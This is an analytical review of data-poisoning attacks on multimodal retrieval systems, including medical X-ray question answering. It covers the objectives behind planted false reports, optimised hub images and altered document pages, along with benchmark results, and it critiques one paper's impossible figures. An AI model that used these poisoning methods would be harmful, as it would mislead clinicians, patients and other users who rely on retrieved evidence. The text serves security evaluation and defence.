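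Much of that fall comes from how F1 is calculated. A reader who always catches half of the poisoned reports and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones would have an F1 of 0.51 with 20 poisoned reports and 0.16 with two, because there would be about as many false alarms but far fewer correct detections. The low scores do mean that a hospital would waste a lot of time on false alarms, but not that each poisoned report is harder to recognise when there are fewer of them.

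The two readers also saw only the texts, so they could not notice that a report contradicted its X-ray or that someone had altered the image. The NewsCLIPpings researchers came closer to the right test by showing crowd workers each photograph with its caption. For a medical store, the equivalent would be to give radiologists complete entries, most of them genuine, and record how many poisoned ones they catch and how many genuine ones they reject.

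## The Cross-Modal Conflict Injection attack on medical systems

In August 2025, Zuo and colleagues released MedThreatRAG, a set of three attacks on medical multimodal RAG. One plants false reports, another plants synthetic X-rays, and the third, Cross-Modal Conflict Injection (CMCI), optimises an image and a report together. In the strongest test, the F1 score of the medical model LLaVA-Med-1.5 fell from 79.02 to 51.36. The researchers present CMCI as the most damaging of the three attacks, but none of their results isolates its effect, and some of the published figures are mathematically impossible.

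### The knowledge base and the stealth constraint

The attacker submits image-report pairs through the periodic updates of the semi-open knowledge base. A real hospital would probably review some submissions, but the simulation has no review step. It therefore measures what happens after a hospital accepts a poisoned entry, not how likely the hospital is to accept one.

A stealth constraint is meant to keep the entries plausible. If $(I,T)$ is a genuine image-text pair and $(I^*,T^*)$ is the attacker's version, the constraint is

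$$D_{\text{sem}}\big((I,T),(I^*,T^*)\big)\le\epsilon$$

Zuo and colleagues describe $D_{\text{sem}}$ as a similarity measure, such as cosine similarity, but a cosine below a small $\epsilon$ would mean that the attacker's pair is almost unrelated to the genuine one. The formula works as intended only if $D_{\text{sem}}$ is a distance, such as 1 minus the cosine.

Even then, a report with the opposite diagnosis could satisfy the constraint, because medical encoders can place "effusion" and "no effusion" close together. The constraint also compares the poisoned pair with the genuine pair, not the poisoned image with its own text, so it neither requires nor prevents a contradiction between that image and text. The paper gives no value for $\epsilon$. It describes the poisoned entries as plausible enough to evade conventional filters, but reports no test with filters or human reviewers.

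### False reports and synthetic X-rays

The simplest textual attack requires no access to the target's models. The attacker asks a language model such as GPT-4 to write a plausible but false report, for instance by flipping a negation. The white-box version optimises the report over $d$ questions, $Q_1$ to $Q_d$, to maximise

$$\log p_1+\log p_2+\dots+\log p_d$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model answers "No" to question $Q_i$ when given the X-ray and the false report. Each gradient step changes the report's embedding to make "No" more likely. This harms the system only on questions whose correct answer is "yes", which are probably a minority in one of the two test sets.

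The paper also does not explain how to turn the vector that gradient steps produce into the words that a hospital's update channel accepts. Zuo and colleagues assume that the attacker in this version has access to the retriever, but the gradient of an answer's probability has to come from the generator.

The visual attack starts with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that makes a picture by gradually removing noise, fine-tuned here on chest X-rays. Given a prompt such as "no acute cardiopulmonary abnormality", it draws a matching X-ray. The attacker then alters that image to maximise

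$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}}=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\cos\big(f_I(I^{\text{adv}}),f_T(Q_i)\big)$$

This makes the image a hub, close to many questions at once. The objective rewards the entry's similarity only to the question's text, but the system searches with the patient's X-ray and the question together. The published update also doesn't limit pixel changes, so it doesn't ensure that the result still looks like an X-ray.

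### The CMCI objective

CMCI changes both halves of the entry to maximise a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CMCI}}=\lambda_1\cos\big(f_I(I),f_T(T)\big)+\lambda_2\log P(\text{“Normal Bone”}\mid Q_i,I,T)$$

The first term is the within-pair similarity. The second is the log-probability that the generator gives a chosen wrong answer, here "Normal Bone". This log-probability is 0 if the generator is certain to give that answer and becomes more negative as the answer becomes less likely. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each term counts.

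The two terms have very different scales. A cosine can change by at most 2, but raising the answer's probability from 1% to 10% adds 2.3 to its logarithm. The paper does not report the weights, but if they were equal, the optimisation would gain most at first by making an unlikely answer more likely. Once the answer's probability reached 50%, the second term could add only another 0.69, and similarity would matter more.

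Each round updates the image and the text as follows:

$$I\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\big(I+\alpha\nabla_I\mathcal{L}_{\text{CMCI}}\big)\qquad\qquad T\leftarrow T+\beta\nabla_T\mathcal{L}_{\text{CMCI}}$$

The attack updates the image by projected gradient ascent with step size $\alpha$. Here $\epsilon$ limits the change to the image, whereas in the stealth constraint it limits a semantic distance. The text update, with step size $\beta$, doesn't limit the size of the change and again produces a vector instead of words.

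Both updates require gradients from the encoders and the generator, yet Zuo and colleagues say their attacker does not need the model's weights. An attacker could optimise the pair on a substitute model and hope it works on the target, but the researchers report no test of this.

Despite its name, the second term, $L_{\text{misalign}}$, does not measure disagreement between the image and the text. The invented figures below show how the objective can favour a pair whose image and text agree. Both weights are 1, and the attacker wants the highest total.

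| Image | Report | Within-pair similarity | Probability of "Normal Bone" | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractured bone | Normal bone | 0.30 | 60% | 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 |
| Normal bone | Normal bone | 0.35 | 80% | 0.35 − 0.22 = 0.13 |

A contradiction can still arise from the attacker's starting material. If the original X-ray shows a fracture and the pixel limit keeps it visible, a report optimised to produce "Normal Bone" will probably contradict the image. To reward contradiction itself, the objective would need another term, such as the probability that an entailment model assigns to "contradiction".

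The symbol $I$ is also ambiguous. Zuo and colleagues use it for the patient's X-ray when they define the task and for the stored image when they define the attack. In the working system, the generator receives both. If $I$ in the objective is the stored image, the optimisation leaves out the patient's X-ray, which might show an obvious fracture and make "Normal Bone" much less likely.

### High within-pair similarity does not ensure retrieval

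The retriever scores each stored pair against a query made up of the patient's X-ray and question. CMCI's similarity term doesn't include a query, so an entry can score highly on it and still be unlike anything a clinician asks. The answer term does include a question, but it assumes that the poisoned entry is already in the generator's input.

Making the image and text in a pair similar to each other helps retrieval only if at least one of them is already close to the query. A cosine of 0.9 between the image and text vectors means that they are about 26 degrees apart. If the image also has a cosine of 0.9 with the query, the text can be at most 52 degrees from the query, so its cosine with the query is at least 0.62. If the image is at right angles to the query, the text's cosine with the query can't exceed 0.44.

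An attacker could arrange this by starting with an X-ray that resembles those of many patients. This is plausible because chest X-rays look much alike, but much of the retrieval success would then come from the choice of starting image.

Zuo and colleagues call their selection rule "Top-M" and describe a poisoned entry displacing a genuine one, but the published rule keeps every entry whose score reaches a threshold. Under that rule, the poisoned entry would join the genuine one. It could displace the genuine entry only at the next stage, when the reranker keeps a fixed number of entries.

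The paper's evidence about where the entries lie is a t-SNE plot, which compresses many-dimensional vectors into a few dimensions. The main text describes CMCI samples as close to the text embeddings, which would suggest high within-pair similarity. The caption instead describes adversarial images as close to genuine images, a different property that would help with searches that use an image. Distances between groups in a t-SNE plot also don't reliably reflect the original cosines. The paper reports neither those cosines nor how often the system retrieved a poisoned entry, so its claim that CMCI degrades retrieval is untested.

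### Results on chest X-rays

In the tests, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and Qwen-VL, a general vision-language model from Alibaba, answered questions about two public collections of chest X-rays and reports, IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR. The retrievers were CLIP and OpenCLIP. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, and lower scores under attack mean more damage.

| Condition | LLaVA-Med, IU-Xray | LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen-VL, IU-Xray | Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR |
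|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 58.00 | 88.37 | 53.63 | 75.54 |
| Clean retrieval | 79.02 | 91.45 | 72.46 | 85.98 |
| Text poisoning, 15% | 60.40 | 92.62 | 66.80 | 80.36 |
| Image poisoning, 15% | 71.12 | 85.84 | 68.75 | 81.84 |
| Mixed poisoning, 15% | 59.26 | 80.99 | 65.24 | 78.25 |
| Text poisoning, 35% | 53.73 | 86.28 | 60.42 | 72.34 |
| Image poisoning, 35% | 67.17 | 84.22 | 64.14 | 76.54 |
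| Mixed poisoning, 35% | 51.36 | 74.93 | 57.35 | 68.19 |

The abstract reports a reduction of "up to 27.66%", but this is the drop from 79.02 to 51.36, so it should be 27.66 points, or 35% in relative terms. Clean retrieval had added 21.02 points to LLaVA-Med's score, so the attack removes that gain and leaves the system 6.64 points below LLaVA-Med without retrieval. For Qwen-VL on IU-Xray, the poisoned system still outperforms the model without retrieval.

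The discussion of the results does not match the table. Its starting score of 58.00 is labeled "clean" but is the score without retrieval. It gives 47.08 as the F1 under mixed poisoning, but that is the precision in the table. It also gives 59.10 as the F1 under 35% image poisoning, where the table has 67.17.

Zuo and colleagues do not define the 15% and 35%, though they call 35% a "minimal perturbation density". If it is the share of the knowledge base that is poisoned, it is far from minimal. At that share, even if poisoned entries were retrieved no more often than genuine ones, the chance of at least one in the top five would be $1-0.65^5$, or 88%, without any optimisation. They conclude that even a single planted entry can steer answers, but none of their tables includes results for a single entry.

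The rows labelled "mixed" may not contain CMCI entries. According to the data description, the poisoned pairs came from image generation and negation flips, the methods used in the visual and textual attacks. If "mixed" means a combination of those two, the tables contain no result for CMCI. Even if it means CMCI, the tables lack a comparison with pairs whose image and text agree but make the same false claim, which could separate the effect of the contradiction from that of the falsehood.

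Text poisoning alone causes a fall of 25.29 points on IU-Xray, nearly all of the 27.66-point fall under mixed poisoning. At 35% poisoning, the mixed attack did more damage than the two separate attacks added together in only one of the four comparisons, LLaVA-Med on MIMIC-CXR, although Zuo and colleagues describe combining images and text as synergistic. Adding the separate effects is a fair test of synergy if the mixed attack includes each attack at the full 35%. If 35% is the total for both, the test is too strict, and some synergy remains possible.

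The paper's comparison between models is also wrong for IU-Xray. The paper reports that Qwen-VL scored lowest in every attack scenario and attributes this to the model's lack of medical training. On IU-Xray, Qwen-VL had the higher F1 in four of the six attacks, including the strongest. It had the lower F1 in all six on MIMIC-CXR.

A separate experiment applied 15% mixed poisoning to the retriever, reranker or generator alone. On IU-Xray, F1 fell to between 55.15 and 57.37, lower than the 59.26 under the ordinary 15% mixed attack. On MIMIC-CXR, F1 was higher than under the ordinary attack, at 85.18 to 86.42 compared with 80.99. The paper doesn't explain how an attacker who can only add entries would poison a single component.

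Zuo and colleagues conclude that the generator is the most vulnerable component. They report an F1 of 55.15 for generator poisoning on IU-Xray, but the precision and recall in the same row give 57.48. Recalculated the same way, F1 is 57.04 for retriever poisoning and 57.20 for reranker poisoning, so poisoning the generator reduced F1 the least. It lowered accuracy the most, but only by 1.47 points more than poisoning the reranker.

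### Figures that cannot all be correct

In an earlier paper, *RULE*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-Med-1.5 on yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 wrote from IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR reports, such as "Is there any pulmonary nodule?" Without retrieval, the model's accuracy and precision on both datasets match the MedThreatRAG baseline to two decimal places. This suggests that Zuo and colleagues used the same questions or took the baseline from *RULE*.

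However, recall on MIMIC-CXR is 79.38% in *RULE* but 97.21% in the MedThreatRAG paper. Finding more of the true "yes" cases at the same precision should raise accuracy, here by about eight points, but both papers report an accuracy of 75.79%.

A simple calculation can test every row. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". With accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$ as fractions, the system wrongly answers "no" to a share $\pi(1-R)$ of all questions and wrongly answers "yes" to a share $\pi(R/P-R)$. Together these are all its errors, $1-A$, so

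$$\pi=\frac{1-A}{1+R/P-2R}$$

This assumes that the system answers every question with "yes" or "no". The result should then be the same in every row, since poisoning the knowledge base doesn't change the correct answers. Some of the LLaVA-Med results give:

| Condition | Implied share of "yes" questions, IU-Xray | Implied share, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean retrieval | 28.8% | 59.2% |
| Text poisoning, 15% | 24.4% | 124% |
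| Text poisoning, 35% | 25.0% | 78.4% |
| Image poisoning, 35% | 29.0% | 56.4% |
| Mixed poisoning, 35% | 26.9% | 53.7% |

The impossible share of 124% comes from the row in which 15% text poisoning appears to improve F1 on MIMIC-CXR from 91.45 to 92.62. With that row's precision and recall, accuracy would have to be at least 86.2%, but the table lists 81.79%. At least one figure in the row is therefore wrong, so the apparent improvement doesn't need a medical or technical explanation.

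Other patterns are hard to explain if each condition was measured separately. On IU-Xray, LLaVA-Med's recall is 1.2 times its precision in all eight rows. That ratio equals the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions whose correct answer is "yes", so the model would have answered "yes" equally often in every condition, even under an attack designed to make it answer "No".

Many of the attacked scores are also round fractions of the clean ones. On IU-Xray, precision, recall and F1 all fall to 65% of their clean values under 35% mixed poisoning, and to 75% under 15% mixed poisoning. For Qwen-VL, each attack lowers accuracy and precision by almost exactly the same percentage on both datasets, for example 20.1% under 35% mixed poisoning. Counting right and wrong answers to two different sets of questions would rarely produce such agreement, but multiplying the clean scores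 by fixed factors would. The paper does not explain the pattern or link to code or raw answers that could show how the scores were produced.

### Later work

Aston University lists the paper by Zuo and colleagues as a preprint dated 24 August 2025, with no journal or conference version. No replication is known. The closest independent test comes from Yang and colleagues, whose attack also used LLaVA-Med with IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR. They cite MedThreatRAG but compare their attack only with LIAR, a text-only method. They say that most existing multimodal attacks require knowing users' questions in advance and that theirs does not.

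The next table compares LLaVA-Med's accuracy on yes-or-no or true-or-false questions in the three studies. The figures from Yang and colleagues are converted from scores corrected for guessing, and their figures under poisoning are averages for two retrievers.

| Study and dataset | No retrieval | Clean retrieval | Poisoned retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, IU-Xray | 75.5% | 77.2% | – |
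| Zuo and colleagues, IU-Xray | 75.5% | 86.7% | 71.2% (35% mixed) |
| Yang and colleagues, IU-Xray | 57.3% | 86.3% | 78.0% (under 1%) |
| Xia and colleagues, MIMIC-CXR | 75.8% | 67.4% | – |
| Zuo and colleagues, MIMIC-CXR | 75.8% | 89.8% | 73.8% (35% mixed) |
| Yang and colleagues, MIMIC-CXR | 83.0% | 82.9% | 76.7% (under 1%) |

The clean score of about 86% on IU-Xray is plausible, since two studies reported it. The large benefit from retrieval on MIMIC-CXR has less support. Yang and colleagues found almost no benefit there, and Xia and colleagues found that plain retrieval made answers worse. They attribute the weaker results on MIMIC-CXR partly to its long reports, which tend to confuse the model. They also found that 58.7% of the retrieval system's errors on MIMIC-CXR were on questions that LLaVA-Med had answered correctly without retrieval. Genuine reports can evidently mislead the model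 too, so a wrong answer after retrieval does not by itself indicate an attack.

The general claim that poisoned image-report pairs can make a medical system less accurate is still supported, mainly by the later study. By poisoning under 1% of the knowledge base, Yang and colleagues reduced LLaVA-Med's accuracy by about eight points on IU-Xray and six on MIMIC-CXR. When the system retrieved a poisoned entry, its accuracy was 64.0% on IU-Xray and 61.7% on MIMIC-CXR. The semi-open knowledge base also remains a reasonable description of how an attacker might insert entries.

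The idea that contradiction causes the damage has no comparable support. Yang and colleagues avoid obvious contradictions, arguing that a generator with medical training may reject or correct a diagnosis that does not fit the image. They treat a visible conflict as a weakness in an attack, whereas CMCI is named and described as working through conflict. Neither study compared contradictory pairs with matching pairs that make the same false claim.

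## What poisoned pairs do to retrieval

Unlike Zuo and colleagues, Ha and colleagues measured how their attacks affect retrieval. Their paper was released in February 2025 and published in 2026 at ACL, a language-technology conference. In one test, the planted entry reached the generator for 88.8% of questions and the true entry for only 8.8%. But the generator received only one entry per question, so a planted entry that ranked first always excluded the true one. When a system passes several entries to the generator, the true entry is often still among them.

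### One planted entry for one question

In the attack on single questions, the attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, writes a caption that supports the wrong answer, and has an image generator make a matching picture, as in the white dress example. This version needs no access to the system's models. An attacker with access to the retriever can then alter the picture, within a limit on pixel changes, to raise its cosine similarity to the question. This objective does not include the caption or the wrong answer.

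Ha and colleagues tested the attack on 125 questions from MultimodalQA, a dataset of questions about images, text and tables, with CLIP as the retriever. The planted entry reached the generator for 111 questions, the true entry for 11, and some other entry for three. The system gave the attacker's answer to 71 questions, or 56.8%, compared with 22.4% under the basic attack.

For at least 40 of the 111 questions, the generator received only false evidence and still did not produce the attacker's answer. Exact-match marking may account for some of those 40, but retrieval was not the limiting factor in this attack.

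### What a 31% lead does to a ranking

On average, the poisoned images were 31.2% more similar to the question than the true images were. Suppose the shop's photograph of the Alder chair has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the shopper's question, a typical score for CLIP. The attacker's picture would then score 31.2% higher, or 0.25 × 1.312 = 0.328. The other figures in the table are invented.

| Entry | Cosine with the question | Rank before | Rank after |
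|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's picture | 0.328 | – | 1 |
| The shop's photograph of the Alder | 0.250 | 1 | 2 |
| A similar chair | 0.235 | 2 | 3 |
| A matching table | 0.220 | 3 | 4 |

The picture's vector is only about five degrees closer to the question's, at 71 degrees instead of 76, even though the lead sounds large. Both images are still nearly at right angles to the question, but this small difference is enough because the genuine entries all have low scores too.

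If the system keeps one entry, the attacker's picture replaces the shop's photograph. If it keeps two, the generator receives both, and the entry that drops out is the similar chair, which was no use anyway. More generally, suppose the true entry ranked $r$-th in the clean store and $p$ planted entries outscore it. It then ranks $(r+p)$-th, and the retriever still returns it if

$$r+p\le k$$

where $k$ is the number of entries the retriever keeps. A single planted entry can therefore displace only a true entry that was in last place on the list. With $k=1$, the last place is also the first.

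Although the planted entry scored higher on average, it did not reach the generator for 14 of the 125 questions, presumably because a genuine image scored unusually high or the altered picture scored unusually low.

### One entry for every question

The second attack uses the same planted entries against all questions. An attacker with access to the retriever makes the image a hub by maximising the sum of its cosine similarities to all the questions, as in the visual attack of Zuo and colleagues. Five such entries, each with an image built from random noise and a caption stating only that the entry is relevant, cut recall of the true entries on MultimodalQA to 1.6%, or two questions in 125.

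A single hub takes up only one place in a top-five list, but five hubs can fill the list. With $p=5$ and $k=5$, the true entry drops out if all five hubs outscore it, even if it ranked first in the clean store.

An attacker with access to all three stages can add the reranker and the generator to the objective:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[\lambda_1\cos\big(f_I(I),f_T(q_i)\big)+\lambda_2\log P_{\text{reranker}}(\text{“Yes”})+\lambda_3\log P_{\text{generator}}(b)\Big]$$

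Both probabilities depend on the question and the planted entry. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts, and $b$ is a useless reply that the attacker wants for every question. Ha and colleagues report that a single planted entry reduced accuracy to 0%.

On MultimodalQA, the full-access attack had almost no effect when the reranker and the generator were different models. This is probably because one image then has to push two models towards different outputs, and changes that help with one may not help with the other.

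The 0% accuracy is good evidence that the generator lost the true entry, but weaker evidence that the planted entry corrupted its reasoning. Accuracy alone cannot separate the two effects, because the test used only questions that both generators had missed without retrieval. If the planted entry displaces the true one, accuracy should fall close to zero even if the planted entry is a blank page.

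### Searches that use a picture and a question

*Poisoned-MRAG* (March 2025, later renamed *MRAG-Corrupter*) studies systems whose users submit a picture with a question. It sets two conditions for the attack. The retrieval condition requires the planted pairs to be among the $k$ entries that the retriever returns for the target query. The generation condition requires the model to give the attacker's answer when given those pairs as evidence.

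The two variants satisfy the retrieval condition differently. In the mismatched variant, which the paper calls "dirty-label", the attacker stores a copy of the target query's picture with a false text. No stored image can be closer to the user's picture than a copy of it, so the attacker does not need to compute any gradients.

In the matched, or "clean-label", variant, the attacker starts with a picture that fits the false text, then adds a bounded perturbation that moves its vector towards that of the user's picture. A person who opens the entry sees an image and a text that agree, but the retriever scores the image as a close match for the user's picture.

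The invented figures below show the difference for a retriever that averages the image's and the text's similarity to the query. This simplifies the real scoring, which combines the image and text before comparing the result with the query.

| Entry | Image similarity | Text similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine entry with another photograph of the same object | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Mismatched: the user's own picture with a false text | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
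| Matched, before the perturbation | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Matched, after the perturbation | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The matched entry initially ranks below the genuine one, so the attacker has to optimise its picture to raise its rank. As the picture's vector moves towards that of the user's picture, it may move away from that of the entry's own text. A consistency filter that uses the same encoder could then flag a mismatch that a person would not see.

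A mismatched pair isn't always contradictory. If a user photographs a bridge and asks when it opened, a planted entry that pairs that photograph with the wrong year is false but not contradictory, because the photograph contains no evidence of when the bridge opened.

*Poisoned-MRAG* reports that planting five pairs per query made the system give the attacker's answer for up to 98% of target queries. False pairs about the right subject had retrieval rates of only 0.01 to 0.03 when the attacker had not optimised them for retrieval, so nearly all the retrieval success came from making the pairs resemble the query.

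Unoptimised fakes did better in the tests by Ha and colleagues. The type of search may explain part of the difference because, as with hubs, a planted image faces stronger competition when the query is also an image.

The main tests used 50 queries per dataset, so the 98% figure means 49 successes, and the true rate could be as low as about 89%. The figure also depends on conditions that favour the attack, because the five planted pairs can fill a five-place list and leave no room for genuine evidence. In a list of ten, at least five entries would have to come from elsewhere.

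The mismatched variant also assumes that the attacker has the exact picture the user will submit. That is plausible for a widely shared image, such as a company's logo or a famous press photograph. It is much less plausible for a bridge that each visitor photographs from a different spot. The attacker's picture would then differ from the user's and lose its perfect image score.

*PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2025) describes one attack that needs a single planted entry for a target query and another that extends the effect to a whole class of queries, so the attacker would not have to predict one exact picture. The paper reports that the attacks worked across several retrievers, generators and sets of queries.

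### Pictures of document pages

Some systems store each page of a PDF as an image, which preserves charts and layout that text extraction loses. The retriever compares a text question with the page images, and the generator reads the pages that the retriever returns. The entries have no separate captions for the images to contradict. But the image alone determines the ranking, as in the pipeline of Ha and colleagues, so these systems are a useful test of how much an altered image can affect retrieval.

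Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, planted one altered page in a store of 1,000. They started from a page irrelevant to every query and limited the change to 8/255. They optimised the page to increase both its similarity to the target queries and the probability of the attacker's reply. For attacks on specific queries, they also penalised similarity to other queries, and the retriever never returned the altered page for unrelated ones.

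Of the three embedding models compared, CLIP is the oldest and was not trained on documents. GME and ColPali are newer and much better at finding pages. ColPali ranked the right page first for 67% of queries and GME for 58%, compared with 21% for CLIP. The table gives the share of target queries for which the altered page was retrieved, and its ranges cover three generators.

| Target | Position | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
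|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | First | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| One query | Top five | 100% | 80–100% | 100% |
| Five related queries | First | 80–88% | 12–20% | 20–24% |
| Five related queries | Top five | 80–92% | 56–72% | 56–68% |
| All queries | First | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |
| All queries | Top five | 99–100% | 5–6% | 13–19% |

The figures for attacks on a single query come from only five starting pages per combination of models, so 40% means two successes. Even so, all three models were vulnerable when the attacker knew the query, but ColPali and GME never ranked the attacker's page first when it targeted every query.

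Shereen and colleagues attribute this resistance to the shape of the embedding space. In two-dimensional plots, CLIP's queries cluster apart from the pages, so one image can move close to all the queries. The queries of ColPali and GME are spread among the pages, and no single point is near them all.

ColPali also scores pages in an unusual way. It keeps many vectors for each page and several for the query. For each query vector, it finds the best match on the page, and then it adds up these best scores:

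$$S(q,I)=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\ x_i\cdot y_j$$

Here $x_i$ are the query's vectors and $y_j$ are the page's. To score well on every query, a page would need a match for nearly every word users might type. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because GME uses one vector per page and also resisted the attack.

Better retrieval probably also contributed. An altered page has to outscore the best genuine page, and a model that reliably finds the right page gives it a high score relative to the rest. CLIP missed the right page so often that an altered page could outscore the genuine ones more easily.

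The results for CLIP also fit the displacement rule. Planting one page to attack all queries cut the share of queries with the right page in first place from 21% to between 2% and 4%, but the share with the right page in the top five fell only from 44% to 43%. A system that keeps five results therefore lost almost none of the true evidence it retrieved before the attack.

### The effect of showing more entries

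Genuine entries retrieved alongside a planted one can weaken its effect. Ha and colleagues found that their attack on single questions did less damage when the generator received two entries instead of one.

Shereen and colleagues measured the same effect by scoring how similar the system's reply was to the one the attacker chose, with 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. With CLIP as the retriever and a page altered to target all queries, the score was 0.93 when the generator received one page and −0.02 when it received five. The altered page was almost certainly still among the five, but it no longer controlled the reply.

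That protection arises partly because the attackers had optimised the image for a generator that would receive no other pages. When they optimised it alongside four other pages, the score with five pages rose to 0.54. With ColPali and GME, the scores stayed near zero even then.

One score in this comparison looks wrong. With ColPali and a single retrieved page, the attack on all queries scores 0.98, although the altered page never ranked first with ColPali in the main test. This is almost the same as the 0.99 scored when the generator received the page directly, so the 0.98 may come from a run that skipped retrieval.

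### Other retrievers

Results differ on whether an altered image works on a retriever other than the one the attacker used to make it. Ha and colleagues report that their attack on single questions transferred effectively across four retrievers without further optimisation. In the tests by Shereen and colleagues, embedding models never retrieved images made for a different model, even in the top five.

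The starting images may explain much of this. Ha and colleagues begin with a picture of the thing the question asks about, which any competent retriever should score fairly well even if the perturbation has no effect. Shereen and colleagues begin with an irrelevant page, so only the perturbation can bring it near the query. Showing that a perturbation transfers would require comparing the altered picture with the unaltered one on the new retriever.

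Another result from the document tests supports this explanation. Shereen and colleagues asked two commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5, to draw pages aimed at one query, without any optimisation. Gemini's pages ranked first in every run on CLIP and GME and in three of five runs on ColPali. On GME, they beat the optimised pages. The images contained readable words, which the embedding models could evidently use.

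Gemini's pages were retrieved more often than GPT-5's but were less persuasive. When the generator received one of Gemini's pages, its reply scored 0.40 to 0.55 for similarity to the attacker's answer, about the same as with pages whose optimisation had failed to transfer. GPT-5's pages ranked first in only 20% to 40% of runs, but replies generated from them scored roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

Shereen and colleagues conclude that attacks without access to the models are ineffective even against single queries. That is a fair conclusion about transferred perturbations, but it understates the risk from the drawn pages, because a page with relevant text in plain words does not depend on the details of one encoder. The drawn pages did fail in broader attacks. They ranked first for 1% of queries when aimed at five related queries, and were never retrieved when aimed at all queries.

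Optimising an image on several models at once widens the attack but leaves less room to optimise for each model. A page made for one query using all three embedding models still ranked first every time on CLIP, but it never ranked first on GME, where a page made for GME alone had done so in 60% to 80% of runs.

### What reranking removes and what it lets through

A reranker scores relevance, not truth, so it can reject an unrelated image whose vector is close to the question's and still let through content that is relevant but false. The next table adds invented reranker scores to the Alder example.

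| Candidate | Cosine with the question | Reranker's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hub made from noise, with a caption that claims relevance | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Attacker's picture of the Alder, "white seat" | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Shop's photograph of the Alder, "oak dining chair" | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The reranker moves the hub from first place to last, but the attacker's picture now ranks first. Judged by relevance, this ranking is correct, because the shopper asked about the colour of the seat, and the false caption names a colour while the genuine one does not. A caption that an attacker writes to answer a particular question will often be more relevant to it than a caption written for general use.

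A reranker also can't restore an entry that the retriever dropped. If five hubs fill the candidate list, the reranker can only pass the least implausible one to the generator. The operator could set a minimum score and return nothing below it, so that the system would give no answer instead of a useless one.

Shereen and colleagues ran a relevance check much like this one, asking three vision-language models whether the pages returned under their attack on single queries could help answer the query. The attackers either ignored the check, optimised the image against the other models, or optimised it against the model doing the check.

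| Model that checks relevance | Attacker ignores the check | Optimised on other models | Optimised on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 63% | 63% | 99% |

The percentages show how often, on average, the model called the page relevant. Two of the three models rejected nearly all the altered pages, which were originally irrelevant and still looked irrelevant. SmolVLM accepted most of them without any extra effort by the attacker, so the results depend heavily on the choice of model.

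Each of the three rerankers was easy to fool when the attacker could optimise against it directly, but optimising against the other two did not help. Operators can therefore make this kind of attack considerably harder by keeping the reranker's identity secret or using one whose weights are not public. The same precaution would do little against the white dress entry, because any reranker that interprets the question correctly would already score it as relevant.

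## Which source a model believes when image and text disagree

When the retriever and reranker let a contradictory pair through, the generator can answer from the image, answer from the text, or report that the two conflict. In published tests, only a few of the strongest models regularly report the conflict. The others usually answer from one source without mentioning the conflict, and which source they use depends on the model, the question and how clearly the answer appears in each source.

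### How often models report the conflict

The CLASH benchmark measures all three outcomes. For each photograph and altered caption, Popordanoska and colleagues asked models about the changed detail and offered four options: the answer that matches the image, the answer that matches the caption, a plausible wrong answer, and "Conflicting information – cannot answer". The rows below don't add up to 100% because some responses gave the plausible wrong answer or didn't follow the required format.

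| Model | Reports the conflict | Follows the image | Follows the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 63.9% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.6% | 69.6% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.5% | 75.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 7.1% | 77.0% | 14.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 0.1% | 32.3% | 44.7% |

When the two leading models missed a conflict, they mostly followed the caption, while cheaper models from the same families mostly followed the image. A company that switches to a cheaper model may therefore lose nearly all of its ability to detect conflicts and change which kind of false evidence works best against it.

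InstructBLIP probably chooses the conflict option too readily, which would inflate its score. When Popordanoska and colleagues paired the photographs with their original captions, it answered only 42.7% of the questions correctly. InternVL 1.5, another open model, had the opposite problem. It answered 92.5% correctly on consistent pairs but detected only about 16% of conflicts. The results on consistent pairs cover only open models, so they don't include false-alarm rates for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

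Popordanoska and colleagues describe the task as spontaneous detection, but they instruct the model to choose the conflict option if the image and description contradict each other. A shop's AI assistant would not normally have that instruction or option, and would probably report fewer conflicts. The answer format also affected the results. When models wrote their own answers under a similar instruction, GPT-4.1 Mini reported 39.9% of conflicts instead of 13.6%, while GPT-5 fell to 81.2%, mainly because it returned more empty responses.

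### False signs in real scenes

The text can also be inside the picture. *SIGNPOST-BENCH* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 20 models can tell where a photograph was taken when the words on its signs and shopfronts have been changed but the buildings, roads and vegetation still match the true location. The benchmark has five versions of each of its 5,111 scenes, so the effect of losing true text can be separated from the effect of adding false text.

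The score in the next table is 100 for an exact location and halves with every 139 km of error. The figures are averages over all 20 models.

| Version of the scene | Score |
|---|---|
| Original signs | 47.1 |
| Text removed | 37.7 |
| New text that suits the place | 44.4 |
| Unrelated text | 30.7 |
| Name of a place on another continent | 29.9 |

False place names cut the score by 17.2 points and raised the median error from 282 km to 1,347 km. But just removing the text lowered the score by 9.4 points, so more than half of the fall comes from losing genuine evidence, and the other 7.8 points come from the false names themselves.

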